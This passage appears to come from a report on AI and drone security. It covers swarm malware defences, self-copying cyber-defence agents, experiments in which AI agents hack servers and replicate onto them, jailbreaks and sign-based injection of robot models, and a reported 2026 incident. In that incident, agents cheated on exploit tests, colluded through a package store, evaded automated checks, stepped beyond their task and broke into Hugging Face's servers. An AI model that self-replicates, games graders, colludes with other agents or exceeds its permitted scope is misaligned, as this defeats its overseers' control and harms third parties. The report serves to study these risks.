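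A run lasts 500 turns, and each drone tries to send one message per turn. The score falls by one for each message that fails or that the malware intercepts. If the malware captures every drone, all remaining messages count as lost, so the worst possible score is −9,000. Hicks and colleagues averaged each result over 1,000 runs.

| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, with the malware switched off | −355 |
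| None | −8,292 |
| Each drone removes footholds on itself | −7,397 |
| Each drone tries to retake others at random | −8,310 |
| Software that learned by trial and error | −7,618 |
| Canary system | −1,578 |
| Canary system on 7 drones, trained software on 11 | −1,488 |

Removing footholds helps only a little, because once the malware fully controls a drone, no defensive software is left on it and another drone has to detect the takeover. Retaking drones at random is no better than doing nothing, probably because most attempts use up bandwidth on drones that don't need retaking.

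The canary system helps the defenders locate infected drones. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number each turn. When the malware takes over a drone, the broadcasts stop, and neighbouring drones treat the silence as a sign of infection. They pass on a warning with the missing drone's number, and any healthy drone that receives it can block or retake the infected one. The system recovered about 85 per cent of the points lost to the malware.

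The learning software did badly alone partly because it had no memory of which neighbours had gone quiet. Hicks and colleagues gave it that information and trained it among drones already running the canary system. The mixed team beat the canary system by 90 points, a small gain compared with the 6,700 points that the canary system had achieved without machine learning.

Retaking a drone stopped the active malware but left the dormant copy in its firmware, so the drones never became clean. The result depends heavily on the malware falling silent when it takes over. Real malware could keep broadcasting the drone's identity number, and the neighbouring drones would then notice nothing. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to use the protocol against its users, and they leave that problem for later work. They took the probabilities from the public competition that supplied the simulation, rather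 than from measurements of real drones.

### False reports within a swarm

An attacker can mislead a swarm without copying any code. Drones in a swarm often adjust their own state to match their neighbours', which keeps a formation together but also lets a false report from one drone change what the others report.

Ren, Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Local Conformity-Based Evolutionary Game Modeling of UAV Swarm Under Byzantine Attack*, modelled this and simulated it with 500 drones. ("Byzantine" is the computing term for members of a network that send false or inconsistent messages.) Each drone observes something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a vehicle is present, and reports to a ground station. Malicious drones report the opposite of what they observe. Honest drones start by reporting truthfully, but each one occasionally copies a neighbour's strategy. It can't see that strategy,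 so it guesses from whether the neighbour's report matches its own observation.

Let ε be the chance that an observation is wrong, β the number of malicious drones per honest one, and P the chance that a malicious drone lies. The share of honest drones that end up reversing their reports is:

- [2ε(1 − ε)(1 + β) + (1 − 2ε)²βP] ÷ [(1 + β) − (1 − 2ε)²]

This comes to 0.59 ÷ 0.86, or about 69 per cent, when observations are wrong 10 per cent of the time, there is one malicious drone for every two honest ones, and attackers always lie. It rises to 74 per cent with equal numbers of malicious and honest drones. The simulations matched the formula, and the layout of the network made almost no difference.

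Ren and colleagues conclude that conformity amplifies the attack. But with no attackers, β is zero and the formula gives 0.18 ÷ 0.36, or 50 per cent, so half of the honest drones would reverse their reports because of ordinary sensor errors and copying. In the main example, making a third of the swarm malicious raises that share only to 69 per cent. The model also represents conformity oddly, since a conforming drone would repeat its neighbours' reports, whereas these drones learn to contradict their own sensors.

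The general risk doesn't depend on this model. If a drone passes on a neighbour's mistake, its message is authentic and its firmware is unaltered, so neither a signature check nor a malware scan will detect the problem. The ground station needs independent evidence, such as a camera image or a report from a drone that hasn't been exchanging messages with the others.

### Defensive agents that are meant to move

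Some military researchers want defensive software that can copy itself between machines. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) summarises a workshop that a NATO research group held in Prague in October 2017. The participants expected that attacks on military networks would move too fast for people to respond to, and that radio links to headquarters would often fail. They proposed agents that would run on vehicles and other devices, fight malware and be able to clone themselves to survive an attack.

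One of the workshop's chairs, Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, later co-wrote *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019), which describes a hypothetical agent called Blue-17 that detects malware on its device. It asks its command centre what to do and, getting no answer, asks two neighbouring agents. They don't reply either, so it deals with the malware alone. A late reply then arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised, disables it and installs a copy of itself on Blue-23's device. In the illustrative timeline, this happens within about five seconds after the reply arrives, and no human approves it.

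Blue-17 behaves much like a worm, but it doesn't have to break in, because the devices it moves to already have a software compartment that accepts agents with the right cryptographic credentials. It would be unable to spread to devices without a compartment. But the compartments are meant to work on any operating system, so differences between platforms would no longer slow its spread among devices that have one. An enemy who captured one agent and its credentials might be able to overwrite all the other agents.

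De Lucia and colleagues write that moving agents between devices "necessarily raises concern for unintended propagation" beyond the intended network, and give the Morris worm and Stuxnet as examples. They want an agent to move freely between authorised devices but nowhere else, and suggest two limits. A certain number of devices would have to approve each transfer, and an agent that detected it was outside its network would have to remove or destroy itself. They say both ideas need more research.

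The approval rule conflicts with the reason for having such agents. Blue-17 acted alone because it got no reply except from the device it was trying to overwrite. If it had needed two approvals, it could not have acted. An enemy could then stop the defenders from repairing their devices by jamming the radios. But without the rule, a single mistaken or captured agent could start copying itself across the network.

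The self-destruct rule works only if the agent still obeys it, and the Toronto prototype worm edited its own list of forbidden addresses. The NATO report's chapter on preventing "killer robots" raises a similar concern about what would happen if a defensive agent got onto a wide-area network, and advises caution about assuming that software boundaries would contain it. The chapter suggests restricting the network itself, giving people a manual override, and separating an agent's rules from the rest of its software so that any change to the rules makes the agent destroy itself.

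The participants disagreed on how tight the limits should be. Kott and colleagues record that some researchers want boundaries designed in from the start, while others would let agents learn without constraints until enough simulations have been run to see what they come up with. For armed machines, the report suggests physically separating the weapons from the systems an agent can reach, so that a rogue agent couldn't fire them.

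## What it takes to copy an AI model onto another machine

The hypothetical agent Blue-17 could clone itself within seconds because its neighbour's device already had a compartment ready to run it. Copying an AI model is harder because most machines have too little memory to hold it and none of the software it needs. An agent that copies itself therefore has to get into the new machine and then prepare it.

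Whether an agent can copy an AI model onto another machine is a separate question from whether it is inclined to try. The experiments below measure ability, and in almost all of them people had told the agent to make the copy.

### Six steps

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the harness and the runtime, which is the software that loads the weights and computes the model's answers. The agent has to:

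1. Gain access to the new machine, through a software flaw, a stolen password or an account it already has.
2. Check that the machine has enough memory, disk space and processing power.
3. Move the weights and the harness there.
4. Install the runtime.
5. Start the copy, give it instructions and check that it answers.
6. Have the copy do all of this again from its new machine.

An agent that fails at step four has only moved some large files. If it fails at step six, it has made one copy, and the owner can stop the spread by deleting that copy.

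The model's size largely determines which machines pass step two. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so for a model with 27 billion parameters:

- At 16 bits per parameter: 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 gigabytes
- At 4 bits per parameter: 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes

Engineers can reduce the memory a model needs by rounding its weights, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The machine also needs spare memory for the text the model is working on.

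Step three is much harder for a model whose developer keeps the weights private. An agent based on Claude or GPT sends questions to the developer's servers and receives text. It would have to steal the weights before it could copy itself. An agent based on an open-weight model can copy the weights from its own machine or download them from a public site.

### Early tests, 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had copied themselves without human help. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the agents could copy themselves onto another filesystem, a separate store of files that may be on the same machine.

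*Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a 2025 study from Fudan University, tested whether AI agents could copy themselves onto a separate device. The agent had to log in through an authorisation service on the laboratory's network, start a container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like its own computer), move its weights and harness there, and launch a copy that could handle outside requests. It already had permission to use the device, so it didn't need to break in. Eleven of the 32 models tested succeeded, including some with only 14 billion parameters that could run on a PC.

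OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on similar tasks and reported failure. The Fudan team credits its success to a better harness, which helped the models plan and recover from errors. If that is right, a poor result in a test like this may reflect the harness more than the model. But the model also mattered, since those with higher general ability succeeded more often.

In *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute gave five models separate tasks in four areas of the copying process: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, setting up on new computers, and staying there. The models could rent cloud computers and get weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

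The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The score counts a task as a success if any of ten attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time could score 50 per cent, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. Such a low success rate per attempt would be a serious obstacle if the first failure alerted someone, but only a minor one if the agent could try again unobserved.

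*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, judges that the Fudan study makes autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and RepliBench makes it "weakly implausible". The two results conflict less than those labels suggest, because Fudan tested the steps together under easy conditions, while RepliBench tested them one by one and made some of them hard. A model can pass the Fudan test and still fail an identity check in RepliBench. The review adds that neither study showed replication continuing through realistic obstacles, such as the need to evade detection.

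The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concluded in February that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities needed for loss of control over long periods in the real world. Three months later, another team got agents to combine several of these abilities in a laboratory.

### Breaking in, copying and continuing

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, tested the break-in and the copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each agent one prompt with instructions to exploit a named server, find the login details and get a full copy of a model and harness running there. They gave no help after that. For the open-weight models, the first agent handed the copying to a second one, because a single agent tended to run out of context partway through.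 A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Runs | Full control of the server | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
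| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, the same rate as the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine, rather than copying their own. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a server and set up another developer's model.

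The Claude models broke into the servers easily, and almost all the improvement between versions came in the later steps. This is consistent with the servers' weak security. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. Each also kept its login details where someone who had broken into the web application could find them, which Air and colleagues say is rare on real servers.

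Most failures in the copying stage have been attributed to models running out of room for text and to transfers timing out, rather than to limits on the models' capability. But copies of a real worm would run into the same problems unless somebody improved the harness.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second server, moved its weights and harness there, passed on the original prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third server, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

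Each server had a different flaw, which the prompt didn't describe. But the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next server, so the copies never had to search for a target. If every step had a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would succeed without retries about once in 27 attempts (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). One completed chain shows that a copy can make further copies, but gives little indication of how often that would happen.

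### How many attempts a copy needs

Whether the copies multiply depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts each copy makes. As with any worm, their number grows only if the reproduction number R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, is above one. If each copy makes k attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then R = k × p. At one success in three, three attempts produce one new copy on average, which keeps the number of copies level, so each copy must make more than three attempts for the number to grow.

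Which rate to use depends on who is behind the copying. A person building a worm could train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so only the runs without refusals would matter. An unmodified model sometimes refuses, and a copy that refuses is a dead end unless something prompts it again. The break-even number of attempts varies widely:

- Qwen3.6-27B, without refusals: 48 ÷ 16 = 3
- Qwen3.6-27B, counting refusals: 59 ÷ 16 ≈ 3.7
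- Qwen3.5-122B making the first copy, without refusals: 47 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.2
- Qwen3.5-122B making the third copy, without refusals: 94 ÷ 6 ≈ 16
- Qwen3.5-122B making the third copy, counting refusals: 421 ÷ 6 ≈ 70

The larger model did worse at the third copy partly because those servers had different flaws and partly because it refused 327 of 421 times. These samples are also small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be from 22 to 47 per cent, which puts the break-even point between about two and five attempts.

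An outbreak may fail to start even if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. If the first copy makes six attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, it produces two new copies on average. But in about 9 per cent of cases, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09, all six attempts fail and the software doesn't spread.

Time probably wouldn't limit replication. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a figure of ten days for a typical company to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time and produce about 80 more copies. An owner would probably notice sooner if a stranger's model was occupying an expensive GPU, but even one day would allow 24 attempts.

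The copies would run short of suitable servers long before that. Every target in the experiment had a known address, a flaw the model could exploit and a large enough GPU. If only one in a hundred of the servers a copy tries met those conditions, its chance of success would fall from 1/3 to 1/300. It would then need more than 300 attempts to break even, though it could give up on many of them within minutes. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test that step on a large scale.

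The success rate could also improve as the copies spread. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, copies inherited earlier copies' notes on their attempts. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to up to 84 per cent in later ones. At those rates, the break-even point falls from 2.2 attempts to 1.2. The weights hadn't changed, so the gain came from the notes, which were a few pages long and took no time to copy.

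### Moving a large model without anyone noticing

An ordinary worm can be smaller than a photograph and starts working within seconds of arriving. Tom's Hardware objects that an AI worm would have to send many gigabytes to each new machine, which is slow and easy to detect. The strength of this objection depends on the model's size and the connection's speed. The table gives transfer times at full speed over a good data-centre link (1 gigabit per second) and over a modest radio or home connection (20 megabits per second).

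| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | over 1,000 GB | over 2 hours | over 4 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade copied it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |

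On a home or office network, a machine that suddenly uploads 119 gigabytes stands out. In a data centre that runs AI models, people move files of that size every day, and a new program serving a model looks normal. The worm is also most likely to go to those data centres, because they have the GPUs that a copy needs.

An agent can also avoid the upload. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent had the new machine download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The researchers hadn't suggested this. Hugging Face could in principle block such downloads, but it would have to distinguish them from those of ordinary users.

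The main reply to the objection is that small open-weight models need fewer resources. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and it did better than a model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters. Small models have also improved quickly. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31.

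Zhou and Freeman report that current models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, combined them successfully in a third of its runs. The results may differ because Palisade's targets were ordinary GPU servers while Anthropic's were emulated Android devices, or because Palisade split the work between two agents. The small models failed more often than not in both sets of tests.

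Speed is again a problem on very cheap devices. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a model with 9 billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a runtime if it ran at the speed of the team's TV boxes. Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, would give a model about as much computing power as 40 data-centre GPUs. A criminal could rent those GPUs far more easily than keep control of two million TV boxes.

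Such devices are attractive because they are hard to clean. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, told Scripps News that many can't be fixed once somebody finds a flaw, and that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another.

For now, attackers have simpler options, such as ransomware and stolen passwords. An outside expert quoted by Page in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers self-replication less urgent than these ordinary attacks, but a warning of where attacks are heading. That seems fair, since Palisade's results came from undefended servers.

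### Would the model fit on a drone?

A drone's flight controller has far too little memory to run a large AI model. The Pixhawk 6X, a common one, has one megabyte of working memory, and the 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model is about 13,500 times that size.

A companion computer is more likely to have room for the model. Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules come with 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory. At 13.5 gigabytes, the model would barely fit into a 16-gigabyte module, where the operating system and the drone's vision software also need memory, but it would fit comfortably into a 64-gigabyte one. The 16-bit version, at 54 gigabytes, would leave little room for anything else even on the 64-gigabyte module. Jetson Thor, a newer module that Nvidia aims mainly at humanoid robots, has 128 gigabytes and could hold either version.

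Most drones have much less memory. The Orin modules that investigators found in Russian Molniyas cost a few hundred dollars, which suggests they were versions with 16 gigabytes or less. Many small drones have no companion computer at all.

The next obstacle is the transfer, because the 4-bit file takes 90 minutes to arrive over a 20-megabit-per-second link. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, gives a maximum flight time of 55 minutes for its Matrice 350 RTK, a large professional quadcopter, and wind or a heavy load reduces that. Even then, the battery would run out with only about 60 per cent of the model copied. The transfer would also use the drone's whole link, so its operator would probably notice that the video had stopped.

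Suppose the model is already on the drone. To produce each token, the computer has to read essentially all of a conventional model's weights from memory. The 64-gigabyte Orin can read about 205 gigabytes per second, so with 13.5 gigabytes of weights it can produce at most 205 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 15 tokens per second. Anthropic estimated that a model with 26 billion parameters, running at 0.39 tokens per second, would take 71 to 150 hours to set up one runtime, which implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. At 15 tokens per second, that is about two to four hours of uninterrupted work, in addition to the transfer time.

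A battery-powered drone therefore couldn't receive such a model and pass it on in a single flight. A fixed-wing aircraft like the RQ-7B Shadow, which can fly for nine hours, would have the time, but it would also need to carry a suitable computer and stay in contact with another machine that had one.

A drone spends most of its time on the ground, where its limited flight time doesn't restrict a transfer. In a charging dock with a 100-megabit-per-second Wi-Fi connection, the 13.5-gigabyte file would arrive in 18 minutes, leaving the rest of the night to set up the copy. An interrupted transfer can also resume the next day. Fleet operators therefore have more reason to worry about the hangar network than about the connection in flight.

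A smaller model would ease all of these limits. At 4 bits, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on an 8-gigabyte module and takes half an hour to send over a 20-megabit-per-second link. Zhou and Freeman tested such a model on hardware including the Jetson Nano, an older and less powerful board from the same family as the modules in drones. But spreading between drones takes more than setting up a runtime on hardware that one already controls, and no published test has shown a model of that size breaking into a drone, installing itself there and moving on to another.

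### Steering the drone from a server

An agent can fly a drone without running on it. The model can stay on a server with plenty of memory and send its orders over the network, as in the system Ramos Silva and Burke built. The delay of a few seconds matters little for orders such as "fly to this point", because the flight controller keeps the drone balanced. An intruder with stolen login details for a fleet's control system could connect such an agent without moving the model's weights.

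The harness could still spread without the model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a small set of text files defines an agent and the model runs elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying those files, which takes a fraction of a second. If one company runs the model for all the copies, it can stop them by closing their accounts, unless the copies can switch to another provider.

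Where the model runs also determines what happens when the operator cuts the drone's link. If the model and the harness are both on the server, the drone stops receiving orders and begins its lost-link procedure. The agent keeps running on the server, and somebody has to shut it down separately.

If the harness is on the companion computer and the model is on the server, cutting the link stops new decisions from reaching the harness, but earlier ones may still take effect. For example, the autopilot can continue a flight plan that the agent has already loaded, depending on the lost-link settings. The harness could also keep sending the regular messages that the autopilot expects from a ground station, so the autopilot's timer might never run out.

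If the weights are on the drone, the agent keeps choosing actions after the link is cut, and the operator can no longer override them. Jamming would therefore make matters worse, whereas it would probably end the flight if the weights were stored elsewhere.

### Misdirecting a model that already flies

Many attackers would have no reason to install a model on a drone that a model already controls, because they could try to mislead that model instead.

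Accidental errors in status reports misled the models in some of Ramos Silva and Burke's survey flights, and deliberate attempts to mislead models have also worked on robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues used one language model to reword harmful requests until the model controlling a robot complied. Their program also checked that the robot could carry out the answer. They reported success on every task they tried with three systems: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate this way.

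Unlike that attacker, who had to be able to talk to the robot, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues needed only a sign. In *CHAI* (2025), they placed misleading written instructions where a vehicle's camera would see them, and the model that interpreted the image treated the words as guidance. They tested this on drones looking for an emergency landing site, drones tracking an object and self-driving cars, and then on a small physical vehicle. Message signing would not have helped, because nobody had forged a message, and neither would encryption.

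A safety check like the one on Ramos Silva and Burke's server works regardless of why the model issued a command, so it can stop a misdirected drone from leaving its permitted area or flying too low. It can't easily catch a landing on the wrong roof. If the rules allow roof landings and the only evidence that this roof is full of people comes from camera images that the model misread because of the sign, the check can't distinguish the command from any other roof landing.

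## Whether AI agents leave their systems without being told to

To test whether an agent is inclined to copy itself, researchers have to give it some other task and make copying possible without telling it to copy itself. The result then depends heavily on the situation they set up.

### Experiments on inclination

According to Air and colleagues, over half of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. The scenario created this pressure through, for example, a growing workload or a threat to shut the agent down. The agents had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops programs on request.

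When one copy of a program has too much work, an administrator would normally start another, and Kubernetes makes that easy. The setting gave the agent both a reason to copy and a simple way to do it, so an agent that starts too many copies there may be overdoing a routine remedy. The copies also run inside a cluster that the agent already has permission to use, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether it would break into somebody else's machine.

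In an older experiment, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models a stronger motive to leave by assigning them a goal and then letting them discover that their developers were about to replace them. Some models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. The server and the weights file were part of the test, so no model could escape. Salib (2025), in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, treated such results as a reason to worry, but judged that the models of the time weren't smart enough to escape human control.

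Both experiments measure what a model does under this pressure. How often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use also depends on how often the pressure arises. If one job in 10,000 put an agent under it, and half of those agents tried to copy themselves, there would be one attempt for every 20,000 jobs. In 2026 OpenAI accidentally put agents under a different kind of pressure by giving many of them tasks they couldn't complete.

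### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Each requires an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and intended each agent to operate alone, without internet access.

Many of the exercises may have no solution. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent, in its internal tests. Some agents given such exercises looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Of the exercises mentioned in these messages, 93 per cent were among those 198, which made an unsolved exercise about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as any other.

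OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use.

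Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to go through their records and reject any code obtained that way. So they set out to fool it, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the records, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

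Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
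| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, assigned them, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't run the internal research model, and OpenAI limited their questions mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. Their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour.

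### What left OpenAI's computers

The agents' actions extended beyond OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained login details and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used another company's customer account for storage and a third party's web application as a relay.

One agent also placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that repeatedly fetched new commands, ran them and returned the results. The program didn't contain the model, which stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't describe any agent copying the model's weights.

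The way the attack ended is consistent with that. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. If the agents had installed working copies on Hugging Face's servers, those copies could have carried on.

The agents left notes that outlasted them. One agent whose budget was running low passed a file of its findings to another that had the same exercise and far more budget left. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Zhou and Freeman's tests had shown that inherited notes raise a copy's success rate. Here, nobody arranged for the agents to share notes, and a model that hadn't written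 the notes used them. Shutting down every agent would therefore not have been enough while later agents could still read the notes.

### Anthropic, Google and other cases

Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that this had happened in misconfigured security tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

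In that case, both actions and code left the original platform. The package was in a public library of Python code, where software spreads when other people's computers download it, so 15 machines could run the package without it copying itself between them. The model produced the package, but the package did not put a copy of the model on those machines.

Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. This shows that the model's actions crossed a boundary, but not that its weights moved, because an agent can enter a company's systems from a server elsewhere.

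The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. An unsanctioned action may stay inside the test environment, so the count measures overstepping rather than escape. About 8 per cent of runs had a violation, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 14 per cent. At 8 per cent, a developer who ran the same test five times would have about a 66 per cent chance of seeing no violations (0.92⁵). A company running 10,000 agents once each at that rate would see violations in about 800 runs.

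Consumers have begun to encounter milder cases of AI agents doing things they weren't told to do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. It had permission to use the booking system and didn't copy anything elsewhere, but its user hadn't asked it to remove anyone.

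### Persistence, weak barriers or loss of control

OpenAI attributes much of the July attack to the research model's persistence. It had trained the model to keep working on difficult tasks for a long time, and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the model's training runs.

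Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that the agents were essentially no different from a chess program that beats him. He sees such an agent as just a program pursuing its objectives.

The comparison fits the motive, but unlike chess programs, these agents helped each other. They shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some risked failing their own exercises by volunteering for experiments to gather information for the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to the package store.

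The instructions had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues also found many of them acknowledging in writing that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In July, before the full investigation, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI's models had not been "explicitly hacking" and may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later evidence supports Carreira on the lack of malice, but not the idea that the agents didn't recognise what they were doing.

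A few agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan after a third vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. Such restraint seldom changed much, and not every agent shows it. Tuquero mentions a separate case in which an agent invented identities to trick real people into installing malicious code.

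A second explanation is that OpenAI's barriers were more to blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. An agent first tried to reach the internet through the package store on 8 May, and others had succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June staff followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic took the store out of service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the agents' messages, but incident staff hadn't realized that the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

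OpenAI also reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness that its customers get. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of that figure. If it is right, the same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on its instructions and harness. The agents were able to reach Hugging Face because the barriers were weak, but that doesn't explain why they spent days looking for a way out.

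*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, takes a graver view, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The evidence for an early loss of control is substantial. The agents worked around automated security checks at two companies. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating and found between three and six, none of which went through with it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

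The agents did little to keep themselves running. Their reasoning seldom mentioned hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen login details, some agents waited, and one told the board that its access had ended. Several took risks that ended their own runs, which an agent trying to survive would have avoided.

The agents were rogue between 8 and 20 July because they were acting without authorisation and nobody could promptly stop them, since nobody had noticed. OpenAI kept the ability to switch them off, and it stopped the tests within hours of making the connection. It took three more days to shut down the known workloads using that family of models, and it found one more version running on 29 July.

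### Programs in a loop

Some critics object to calling agents "rogue" at all. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as an ordinary program that keeps asking a language model what to do next. After thousands of rounds, he argues, such a program is bound to drift away from what its users wanted. He blames the companies that connect these programs to powerful tools and leave them unsupervised, and he wants regulators to hold those companies liable for the damage.

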